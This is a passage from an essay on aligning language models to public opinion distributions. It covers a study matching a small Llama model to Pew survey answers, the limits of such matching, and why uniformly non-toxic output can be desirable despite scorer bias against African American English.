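A population's distribution is the easiest of the three targets to measure, because surveys already record it. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Nelson Jo (2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small Meta model, to match Americans' answers to multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center. One question was how much priority the federal government should give to increasing spending on education. About 54% of respondents called it a top priority, 34% an important but lesser one, and 8% a lower one, while 4% said the government shouldn't do it. A perfectly matched model would say the government shouldn't do it in about one of every 26 replies.

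Jo measured how much probability must move, and how far along the scale of options, to turn the model's distribution of answers into the survey's, so a perfect match scores 0. The original model averaged 0.22 across all 1,506 questions. After training on 70% of them, it averaged 0.13 on questions left out of training. Adjusting the original model's temperature to fit the survey lowered the average only to 0.17. Changing the temperature can't change which answer is most likely, so more variety helps only if the model gives the right answers more often.

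Training a model on one topic, such as politics, also brought it closer to public opinion on almost every other topic, including trust in institutions.

The training's effect didn't carry over to ordinary writing. Jo asked the original and trained models eight open questions, 100 times each, including what they thought about the death penalty and universal healthcare, and found no discernible difference between their replies. The training had taught the model to pick letters in a multiple-choice test, so a model could match public opinion there and still give everyone the same essay on the death penalty. The trained model also did worse on general knowledge in almost all of the 15 subjects shown. These results come from one tiny model, and larger ones may behave differently.

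Even a perfect match would only describe what people think. If a developer had matched a model to the village before anyone read the bill, the model would have told 30% of its users that doctors could act without consent. A model matched to a slaveholding society would defend slavery as often as its members did. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a matched model will repeat common views more often even when they are harmful, and suggest limiting it to reasonable answers. Developers would need something other than the survey to decide which answers are reasonable. Matching is still useful for predicting a referendum or testing a questionnaire, where the aim is to find out what people think.

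### When uniform values are welcome

People also insult one another at some measurable rate, and hardly anyone would want a chatbot to match it. Rios-Sialer, who regards homogenization as a harm, uses toxicity to show that homogenization can sometimes be desirable. Suppose a program scores each of a model's replies as 1 if it is toxic and 0 if it isn't. If a share $p$ of the replies is toxic, the variance of the scores is $p(1-p)$. The variance is 0.25 when half of the replies are toxic, and about 0.02 when either 2% or 98% are. Developers want the 2% outcome because they think a model shouldn't abuse people, which is a value judgment.

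This kind of uniformity is easier to defend than uniformity of opinion because it mainly restricts how people are treated. The villagers can argue for or against assisted dying without insulting anyone, so a model that is never abusive can still present both sides. The restriction may also help preserve variety, since people who expect abuse may stay out of the discussion. But it excludes some positions, such as the view that members of some ethnic group deserve contempt. Excluding such positions needs the same kind of defence as the prohibition on torture.

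The defence also depends on what the scoring program measures. Dhingra cites research in which reward models trained for safety penalised African American English. If a toxicity score has the same flaw, pushing it towards zero will remove a legitimate way of speaking along with the abuse, and the falling score will look like success. Developers could check for this by asking speakers of the dialect to read a sample of replies the program marked as toxic.
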